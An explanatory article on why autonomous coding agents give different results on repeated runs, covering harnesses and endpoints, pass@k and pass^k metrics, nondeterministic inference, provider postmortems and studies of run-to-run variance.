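# Stability of autonomous coding agents: failed builds, failed tool calls and fallback models

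## What a coding agent is and what stability means

A coding agent is a language model together with a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. A user describes the software they want, and the agent writes it, runs it, reads the error messages and changes the code. It continues this loop until the model's output contains no further actions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples.

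The stability of a coding agent is how dependably it delivers working software when someone repeats the task. Unlike a compiler, which normally produces the same program from the same source file, an agent given the same request twice may deliver a working application the first time and one that does not start the second. Stability matters most to people who want to leave an agent to work unattended, because nobody is there to notice a bad attempt and ask for another.

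### One small task, from prompt to submission

Suppose a user opens an empty folder and asks for a Python web app that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, with instructions for running it on a colleague's machine. A common choice for such an app is Flask, a small library for building web pages. Flask is then the app's one dependency, which is code by other people that must be installed before the app can run.

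The model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open or edit files itself. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. The harness takes the user's request and adds standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a few facts such as the current folder. It then sends all of this to the endpoint, the hosted service through which it reaches the model.

The reply is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows what one looks like in OpenAI's harness: a short record with the name of the tool ("shell"), the command, the folder to run it in and an identifier. The harness runs the command, attaches the output under the same identifier and queries the model again. For the temperature app, the sequence might go like this:

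1. The model outputs a call to list the folder. The harness runs it and returns an empty listing.
2. The model outputs a call to create `app.py`, with the code for the conversion page. The harness writes the file.
3. The next call starts the app. Python stops with the error "No module named 'flask'", and the harness passes that text back.
4. The model outputs the command `pip install flask`, and the harness downloads and installs the library.
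5. The app now starts. The model writes a test which checks that 100°C comes out as 212°F, and the test passes.
6. The model outputs a message with no tool call in it: the app is ready, and `python app.py` starts it.

The model can fix the error from step 3 in step 4 only because the harness included that error in the next request. Willison's *How coding agents work* explains that models are stateless: they retain nothing between calls, so the harness has to resend the whole conversation each time. The conversation keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Near that limit, Claude Code replaces older messages with a summary, and detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

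A run is one attempt at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of the model's messages, tool calls and tool results during that run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) represents a trajectory as a single string, with the opening prompt followed by alternating model outputs and environment responses. Each model output depends on everything before it in the string, so a small difference near the start can carry through to the end.

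The loop in this example ends at step 6 because the model stopped calling tools. Nothing in the loop checks whether the app is any good. According to *How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on Claude Code's loop, a run that ends this way has the result "success", which means the model finished normally. The other results mean that the run reached a limit on turns or spending, or that an error stopped it.

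### The model, the harness and the endpoint

Writers use "agent" loosely. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, applies it to the software alone, comparing the model to a brain and the agent to a body. More often it covers both the software and the model, as in the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", which *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces to a series of engineering posts from early that year. Some papers say "scaffold" instead of "harness". A few use "scaffold" only for what the program assembles before the model runs, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction, arguing that harnesses keep reassembling that material during the run.

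A test of an agent always measures one particular model in one particular harness, so the score can't be attributed to either alone. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that an update to the harness can change which tools are available, how the program manages the conversation and when the loop stops, even if the model stays the same. A single setting can change the outcome. In an example session in Anthropic's guide, Claude runs some failing tests, reads the code, then edits it and reruns the tests. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended that session before the edit.

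A user can keep much of the harness fixed by staying on one version of the program and using the same project instructions, permissions and limits. But the user does not write all the text that reaches the model, because Claude Code adds context of its own, such as a note when a file has changed on disk.

The model is harder to keep constant because a name does not always refer to one model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the model behind a full Claude ID stays the same for the lifetime of that ID, but the promise does not cover the convenience aliases that exist for some earlier models. OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026 lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias that routes requests to `gpt-5.6-sol`. OpenAI also regularly changes the version behind `chat-latest`. A Claude Code user who names no model gets a default that depends on their login method and subscription. Even an exact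 name can stop working, since OpenAI shuts models down after a period of notice.

The user of a commercial service has little control over the endpoint. Bolin writes that with OpenAI's servers, the harness supplies the tools and instructions, but the server decides where they go in the prompt and writes the system message, which has the highest priority. The provider also runs the hardware and the serving software, so its outages affect the user. Some harnesses then switch to a fallback model, a second model that takes over a request when the first cannot or does not answer it, so the pairing changes in the middle of the run. Codex works with any endpoint that implements the same interface, so a user with an open model and enough hardware could run the endpoint themselves. That would remove one source of outside change, but it would not make two runs identical, because models normally pick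 their words partly by chance.

### What counts as working software

The temperature app works in the folder where the agent built it. But the agent installed Flask with a direct command in step 4 and didn't list it in the instructions or in `requirements.txt`, the usual file for a Python project's dependencies. When the colleague copies the folder and runs `python app.py`, they get the error from step 3.

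So the agent did not deliver a runnable build, meaning software that installs, compiles where needed and starts in a clean environment from the instructions supplied. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) measures a nearly identical property called "executable reliability", which is the share of projects that run on a clean machine with only the dependencies the agent listed. A project counts as a failure if a person has to add a package or fix a line.

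Successful compilation is weak evidence that a program will run. It shows very little in Python, where a compile check on `app.py` succeeds even if Flask was never installed, because the check does not load the library. A Java compiler does need the libraries, but the compiled program can still stop at launch if a configuration file or database is missing.

The agent's own tests are better evidence, but they have two weaknesses. First, they run in the folder where the agent has been working, with whatever it installed along the way, so they can miss a faulty dependency list. Vangala and Malik (2026) set out to measure this gap in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*. Second, the tests depend on how the agent understood the request. If it misunderstood what the user wanted, it may well write a test that confirms the misunderstanding.

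A build that runs may still not do what the user asked. The app could install and start without errors but reject every temperature below zero. To catch such failures, evaluators grade the delivered code with hidden tests, which the agent never sees. *RepoGenesis* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build small web services, separately scores whether the service deploys and whether it passes the test cases.

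*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, checks both questions in one procedure. It copies the agent's code into a fresh container (a disposable, isolated system), runs the setup script that the agent wrote, and then runs the hidden tests. Scratch files and build caches from development are not copied, so the code cannot rely on them. However, the containers have no network connection and already include all the required libraries. If an agent forgot to list Flask and the container already held it, the tests would not reveal the omission. The procedure of Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues would reveal it, because it starts from little more than the operating system, but it would also pass an app that runs and gives the wrong temperature. A "success rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these things the graders checked.

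### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Once the graders have settled what success is, they can give each task a probability *p* that a single run succeeds. Three measures build on it. Pass@1 is the probability that one run succeeds, pass@k the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") the probability that all *k* succeed. If the runs are independent, then for a single task

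$$\text{pass@}1 = p, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

The score for a whole benchmark is the average of these values over its tasks.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularized pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, taking it from earlier work. They note that it amounts to letting an oracle with knowledge of the tests pick the best of *k* samples. A user without such an oracle still has to find the good program among the *k* candidates. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of customer service tasks such as changing flight bookings and handling returns. A customer whose booking went wrong isn't helped by the fact that another attempt would have succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues treat pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

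Nobody knows *p* in advance, so evaluators run each task *n* times (with *n* at least as large as *k*), count the *c* successes, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

again averaged over tasks. The fractions only count combinations. Say that an agent attempts the temperature app five times and succeeds four times. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of the five. Four of the ten leave out the failed run, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. It is tempting to put the observed rate of 80% straight into the simpler formulas, but Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased estimate of pass@k, and the same objection holds for pass^k.

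Three imaginary agents all have an average success rate of 80%. Agent A succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Agent C always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |
| Agent B | 80% | 96.8% | 60.8% |
| Agent C | 80% | 80% | 80% |

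Agent A has a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of failing three times in a row, so its chance of at least one success (pass@3) is 99.2%. Its chance of three successes in a row (pass^3) is 0.8³, or 51.2%. For Agent B, we calculate each half separately. On the easy half, both measures are 100%. On the hard half, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% and pass^3 is 0.6³ = 21.6%. Averaging the two halves gives a pass@3 of 96.8% and a pass^3 of 60.8%.

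The average doesn't show the difference because it counts failures without regard to which tasks failed. Over 100 tasks, Agents A and B each fail about 20 in a single round. Agent A's failures can occur on any task, while Agent B's all come from the same 50 tasks. If the whole set is run again, Agent A will have failed about four tasks both times, and Agent B about eight. A retry therefore succeeds more often for Agent A, but Agent B has a higher pass^3 because it never fails on the other 50 tasks. In general, for a fixed average, pass^k is lowest and pass@k highest when every task has the same success rate, and the gap between them narrows as the rates spread out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates pass^k by cubing a 75% success rate to get about 42%. That result is exact if every task has that rate, and is the lowest possible value for a mixed set of tasks with the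 same average.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of averages in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They propose measuring consistency directly by averaging (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if the result is always the same. Agent A scores 0.36, Agent B 0.52 and Agent C 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the score is meaningful only alongside a success rate.

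The best agent depends on how the user will check the work. If they have a reliable test for the finished app and time for three attempts, Agent A is the best of the three. Agent C is more useful to someone who plans to accept whatever the agent produces overnight without checking it, provided they know which fifth of the tasks not to give it.

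## Why identical runs come out differently

Two runs can start with the same model, prompt and empty folder and still produce different programs. Part of the difference comes from the model's random choice of words. The rest comes from the servers that run the model, the company that maintains those servers, and the machine where the agent works. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) sorts the causes by where they enter the run, because each needs a different remedy. For example, a fixed random seed can remove the first cause, but it can't stop a web page from changing between runs.

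### Random sampling

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token it could write next, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The decoder, the part of the serving software that picks the next token, converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. That token becomes part of the text, and the model computes new scores for the next step.

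The temperature setting controls how strongly the decoder favors high scores. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose an agent is about to search a folder and only two tokens are plausible: `grep`, with a score of 2, and `find`, with a score of 1. The decoder picks `grep` 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the decoder skips random sampling and takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

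Above temperature 0, the decoder draws tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the decoder will therefore pick the same tokens again if the seed, model, prompt and arithmetic all stay the same. However, the arithmetic usually changes between runs on a shared server.

### Why temperature 0 does not give identical answers

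Hosted models still give different answers to the same prompt under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The underlying reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

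Thinking Machines Lab showed that differences between identical runs mostly don't come from the order in which a graphics chip's parallel cores finish their work. The calculations that a model needs to produce text normally don't depend on that order, and when a chip multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result is identical to the last bit. Many engineers had blamed the chips because cores that finish in an unpredictable order might also make the order of additions unpredictable.

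The size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, varies with how many people are using the server at that moment. When the batch is large, each core can do its own sums from start to finish. When the batch is small, that method would leave cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and combine the partial results, which changes the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores. The difference rarely matters, but it can change which token scores highest when two are almost tied.

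Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The lab then rewrote the relevant routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of the fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

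Developers of open-source serving software adopted the idea quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support in the serving program SGLang within two weeks, building on the lab's routines. vLLM, another serving program, offers batch invariance as a setting that users have to switch on. Its documentation once limited the setting to Nvidia's H-series and B-series chips, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* now also lists older Nvidia chips and hardware from AMD and Intel. vLLM also has a version for Huawei's Ascend chips.

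Exact repetition is still slow in some uses. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports that a training run with bit-for-bit matching was 2.4 times slower than one without it. Exact repetition can also fail, as *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes for a vLLM test that checks whether two methods of generating text give the same output. Even with batch invariance switched on, the outputs sometimes differed on Nvidia's L4 chips.

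Someone who runs an open model on their own hardware can accept these drawbacks, but a customer of a commercial service can't change the provider's server settings. In November 2026, *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* still listed server-side batching among the reasons an agent's results can vary under greedy decoding.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Batch sizes change from moment to moment, but a change to the hardware or software behind an endpoint can last for weeks while the model's name stays the same. The best evidence comes from postmortems, the reports companies publish after something goes wrong.

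Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September. The first bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer conversations. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which made the problem worse. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

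The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. This matters for coding agents because a single run can involve dozens of requests. If a run made 50 requests and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about a third of runs would contain at least one misrouted request, and most of those would contain only one. Sticky routing concentrates the same number of misrouted requests in fewer runs, so those runs are affected more. A user who started two identical runs that week could have had one normal run and one poor one, with no visible explanation for the difference.

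The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked a question in English may have seen Thai characters in the answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. The third bug was in a compiler for Google's TPU chips. To save time, Anthropic's servers used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and at certain batch sizes the compiled program returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because its engineers believed they had fixed the original problem.

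Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. One reason is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that checks only the final result can miss the mistake. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders have little means of checking this.

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex a month later. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo and the Codex team (2025) reported several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI removed it. A sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex was also replacing long conversations with summaries in more sessions than before, and the team's evaluations confirmed that performance falls as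 a session accumulates summaries.

The harness can change even if the model and its servers don't. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program look frozen. It reversed the decision on April 7, after users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. A second change, on March 26, was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the deletion repeated on every later turn. The model kept working with almost no record of why it had made its earlier choices and became forgetful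 and repetitive, so a user who took a long break could get a worse program than one who kept working.

The third change added an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but after the release Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, found a 3% drop on one of them and withdrew the instruction. AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* reports that OpenAI's head of Codex acknowledged in May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex over the previous 48 hours.

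### The machine where the agent works

In the temperature app from the previous section, the agent ran `pip install flask`. This command doesn't specify a version, so it normally installs the newest one compatible with the machine. If Flask's developers publish a new release between two runs, the second agent builds on different code. If the download server is slow, the installation may time out, and the model may then write the app without Flask.

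Flaky tests can mislead an agent in a similar way. They sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code, perhaps because they depend on the clock or on the order in which two processes finish. If a flaky test passes, the agent moves on, but if it fails, the model may take the failure for a bug and start editing correct code.

Even a harmless difference in tool output changes the model's input. For example, the Python test runner pytest prints how long the tests took, so one run may return "1 passed in 0.03s" and the next "1 passed in 0.04s". The harness includes that line in the next request, and from then on even a deterministic model could respond differently in the two runs.

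Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording tool outputs or working from snapshots to keep such conditions fixed. Their paper is a tutorial and doesn't measure how much of the variation between runs comes from the environment.

### From one token to a different program

Suppose one run of the temperature app begins with "I'll use Flask" and another with "I'll use Python's built-in web server". The first run has to install Flask, and if the agent leaves it out of the instructions, the app can fail on the colleague's machine. The second run needs no library, so a few words in the opening plan determine whether this failure is possible.

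Bjarnason and colleagues recorded a case of this kind. They asked an agent to add a standard way of looping over pages to the `Paginator` class in Django, a large Python web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent assumed that it knew the right file and searched only there. The file was right, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task. The runs split before either had called a tool, so a download server or flaky test cannot have caused the split.

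The case comes from the largest of these experiments, with 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to resolve a real issue from a software project and automated tests check the result. The researchers tested three open models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. In each harness, each model attempted the 500 tasks ten times at the temperature its developers recommend and ten times at temperature 0.

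The best and worst scores in each set of ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in percentage points.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
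| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier for any of the six pairings of model and harness, and three of them still had a standard deviation above 1.5 points. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature 0. For Devstral-2 in the same harness, the temperature made no significant difference.

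Results for individual tasks varied far more than the benchmark scores, because in a score a success on one task cancels out a failure on another. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks in at least one of five attempts (pass@5), but only 15.5% in all five (pass^5). On average, five attempts therefore gave a mixture of successes and failures on about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the most successful pairing, the figure was 27%. The largest gain from making five attempts instead of one, 24.9 points, occurred at temperature 0, where in theory every attempt should have been the same.

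The researchers also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32, respectively. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delays the split, but the runs still separate within about the first 1% of the trajectory, leaving nearly the whole run for the difference to grow.

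These models are far weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, and neither harness summarized long conversations as commercial harnesses do. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents modify 32 web applications through ten successive requests each, provides some evidence on newer models. Over three complete rounds, the overall grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three rounds are too few to measure a standard deviation well, but the sixfold difference suggests that some recent models are much steadier than others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on open models, runs each task several times, as Bjarnason and colleagues advise.

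One way to make runs more consistent is to give the agent firmer guidance about where to look. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) tested this by adding fixed tags that describe the code's structure. The tags raised pass@1 by 3.4 points, but on SWE-bench Verified the variation between runs fell only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance.

### What deterministic inference would achieve

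If the model always gave the same reply to the same input, developers could reproduce a failure by replaying the run. They could also change one line of the harness's instructions and know that any later difference came from that line. vLLM's developers say batch invariance is useful for debugging, testing and reinforcement learning, a form of training that often needs repeatable outputs.

Replaying a whole run requires both a deterministic model and commands that return the same results. Under a strict definition, a trajectory is reproducible if repeating the agent's edits on the same version of the code produces the same files, and rerunning its shell commands produces byte-identical output. A trajectory does not meet this definition if rerunning pytest prints a different duration. Developers can avoid this problem by saving the original outputs and feeding them back to the model, but this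 works only as long as the model keeps issuing the original commands.

Making an agent deterministic would not improve its work. If the most likely sequence of tokens leads to a broken app, the agent delivers the same broken app every time. Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k are then all equal, as they were for Agent C, and trying again does not help the user.

Determinism would also not protect the user from the effects of wording. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the research, cites a finding that changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning produced a median spread of 7.5 points in accuracy across the tasks tested. A deterministic agent might build the temperature app correctly every time a user asks for one that "converts Celsius to Fahrenheit" but get it wrong every time the user asks for one that "turns Celsius into Fahrenheit", and repeating the first prompt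 would not reveal the problem.

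## How much runs vary and what several attempts buy

Customers of a hosted service cannot remove the randomness in an agent's work, but they can measure it by repeating a task and try to work around it by making several attempts and keeping the best one. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka studied both, using 584 runs of a single task in September 2026.

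### 584 runs at one task

In each run, the agent starts with a working Python script and tries to improve it. The script trains a statistical model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight facts such as the airline, route and departure time. The agent may rewrite the script and test up to 40 versions. It has 100,000 flights from 2005 for training and 100,000 from 2006, the evaluation set, for checking its progress. When it finishes, the researchers rerun its final script and score the predictions on a million other flights from 2006, which the agent never sees.

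The score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen late flight a higher risk of delay than a randomly chosen punctual one. Suppose the model gives two late flights risks of 0.8 and 0.4, and three punctual flights risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The late flight has the higher risk in five of the six pairs of a late and a punctual flight, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, a perfect ranking scores 1, and the starting script scores 0.7148. Unlike a pass or fail, the AUC measures how good each delivered program is.

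Study 1 combined six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with six hosted open models and ran each pairing three times. Study 2 combined three of the harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models (GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash) and ran each of the six pairings 52 times under fixed settings. Study 3 ran the same three harnesses 52 times each on the larger GLM-5.3.

Study 1's quality results cover 103 of its 116 runs. Three Codex runs delivered nothing because the gateway to the model rejected the format of Codex's requests. The researchers did not assess eight runs from an extra set that a usage quota cut short, and they excluded two runs that broke the task's rules about data. All 312 programs from Study 2 ran when the researchers scored them, but four of the 156 from Study 3 did not. Outright failures were rare, but every run began with code that already worked.

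The working programs differed much more. The table covers the 302 runs in Study 2 that followed the data rules.

| Harness | Model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pi | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0.7597 |
| Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 0.7590 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 0.7596 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0.7578 |
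| Hermes | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 0.7663 |
| pi | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 0.7695 |

The best and worst pairings differ by 0.0095 on average, while the median standard deviation within a pairing is 0.0107. Variation between runs therefore affects a user's result at least as much as the choice among these pairings. Every run in the table improved on the starting script, by between 0.0007 and 0.0547.

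Very little of this variation comes from the scoring, since retraining some of the delivered programs from scratch changed the AUC by only about 0.0002. The scores differ mainly because the agents wrote programs of different quality. Runs that used more of their computing allowance tended to score higher, but this doesn't prove that more computing would have improved the others. The variation also includes the effects of any changes at the endpoints during the study, as it would for an ordinary customer.

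### How many runs a comparison needs

A team that runs two harnesses three times each and compares the averages may pick the weaker one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated how often this would happen, using every possible set of three runs from Study 2. When both harnesses used the same model, the weaker one had the better average 28% to 44% of the time.

Three runs are too few to reliably distinguish two harnesses on the same model. With a standard deviation of 0.0107 per run, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard deviation of about 0.0087. That is larger than the gap to be detected, since the average scores of two harnesses on the same model differed by at most 0.0053.

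The usual formula for the number of runs needed to compare two averages is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,s^2}{d^2},$$

where *n* is the number of runs of each pairing, *s* is the standard deviation between runs and *d* is the true difference the team wants to detect. The significance level *α* is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and the power 1 − *β* is the chance of detecting a difference that exists. At the customary 5% significance and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the formula becomes *n* = 15.7 × *s*²/*d*². To detect a difference of 0.005 in AUC, the team needs

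$$n = 15.7 \times \frac{0.0107^2}{0.005^2} \approx 72$$

runs of each pairing.

The researchers round 15.7 up to 16 and apply the formula, with a standard deviation of 0.0104, to the largest gaps they observed between harnesses on the two GLM models. Detecting the gap of 0.0067 on GLM-5.3 takes 39 runs of each pairing, and detecting the gap of 0.0039 on GLM-5.3 Flash takes 113. The figure of 72 falls between these because it is for a gap of 0.005. Because the formula squares the difference, halving it quadruples the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, where detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs and a gain of one point takes 36.

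These counts are illustrations, since the researchers picked the gaps after seeing the results. A team planning its own test should use the smallest difference that would change its decision. The formula can also give the smallest difference that a set number of runs can reliably detect. With three runs of each pairing, that is about 0.024, which is nearly as large as the agents' average improvement over the starting script. Even with 52 runs it is about 0.006, so Study 2 was slightly too small to settle the order of the harnesses.

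Switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 made a clearer difference, raising the average score across the three harnesses by 0.0091. Detecting a gap of that size would take about 21 runs of each model. With only one run of each, the smaller model would still score higher 28% of the time. The gain was 0.0152 with pi but only 0.0055 with OpenCode, so testing the larger model in one harness would have been a poor way to predict the gain in another.

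Published comparisons often don't account for variation between runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that improve an agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompts, instructions or harness. In 171 results from nine papers, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and none of the results included a variance estimate. Confirming a margin of that size takes about 5 runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With one run per method, the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench would rank first 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

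### Separating hard tasks from inconsistent agents

The flight study has only one task, so all the variation within a pairing is between runs. On a benchmark, results also vary because some tasks are harder than others. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic that psychologists and medical researchers use to judge how reliable a measurement is:

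$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

Here *σ<sub>b</sub>*² is the variance between tasks, or how much the success rate differs from one task to another. *σ<sub>w</sub>*² is the variance within tasks, or how much repeated runs of the same task differ. An ICC of 1 means the agent always gets the same result on a given task. An ICC of 0 means every task has the same success rate and the results differ only by chance.

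The three imaginary agents from the first section all succeed 80% of the time, so the total variance of their results is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Agent A has the same success rate on every task, which gives an ICC of 0. Agent C always succeeds or always fails on a given task and has an ICC of 1. Agent B succeeds 100% of the time on half the tasks and 60% on the rest, so the variance between tasks is 0.04 and the ICC is 0.04 / 0.16 = 0.25.

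The ICC also determines how often two runs at the same task have different outcomes. If the average success rate is *P*, the chance that one run succeeds and the other fails is 2(1 − ICC)*P*(1 − *P*). Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of two agents with 73% accuracy, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. By this formula, two runs of the first agent would differ in outcome on 13% of tasks, and two runs of the second on 28%.

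The researchers measured ICC on two sets of questions, usually with 64 runs per question. GAIA tests research and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES requires agents to combine facts from several documents. On GAIA, ICC ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the most accurate model, at 77%, but had the lowest ICC, at 0.496. GPT-4o with web search was 64% accurate, with an ICC of 0.735.

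A higher ICC does not always mean a more consistent agent. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.304, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.629. The researchers interpret the increase as better consistency, but the variances they report imply that two runs of GPT-5 had different outcomes on about 19% of these questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's outcomes rarely changed because it was nearly always wrong, and its ICC was low because its success rate varied so little from question to question. The ICC is useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy on the same tasks, but it can mislead when accuracy differs this much.

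It also takes many runs to estimate. On the hardest GAIA level, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.428 after two runs per question and settled near 0.30 only after about 32. With few runs, luck makes the questions look more different from one another than they are.

A team that only wants to measure an agent's average success rate learns more from new tasks than from repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each can give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each, though both total 400 runs. Adding tasks doesn't help a team that cares about one particular task. The GAIA and FRAMES results come from question-answering agents on 2025 models, so the values may not carry over to coding.

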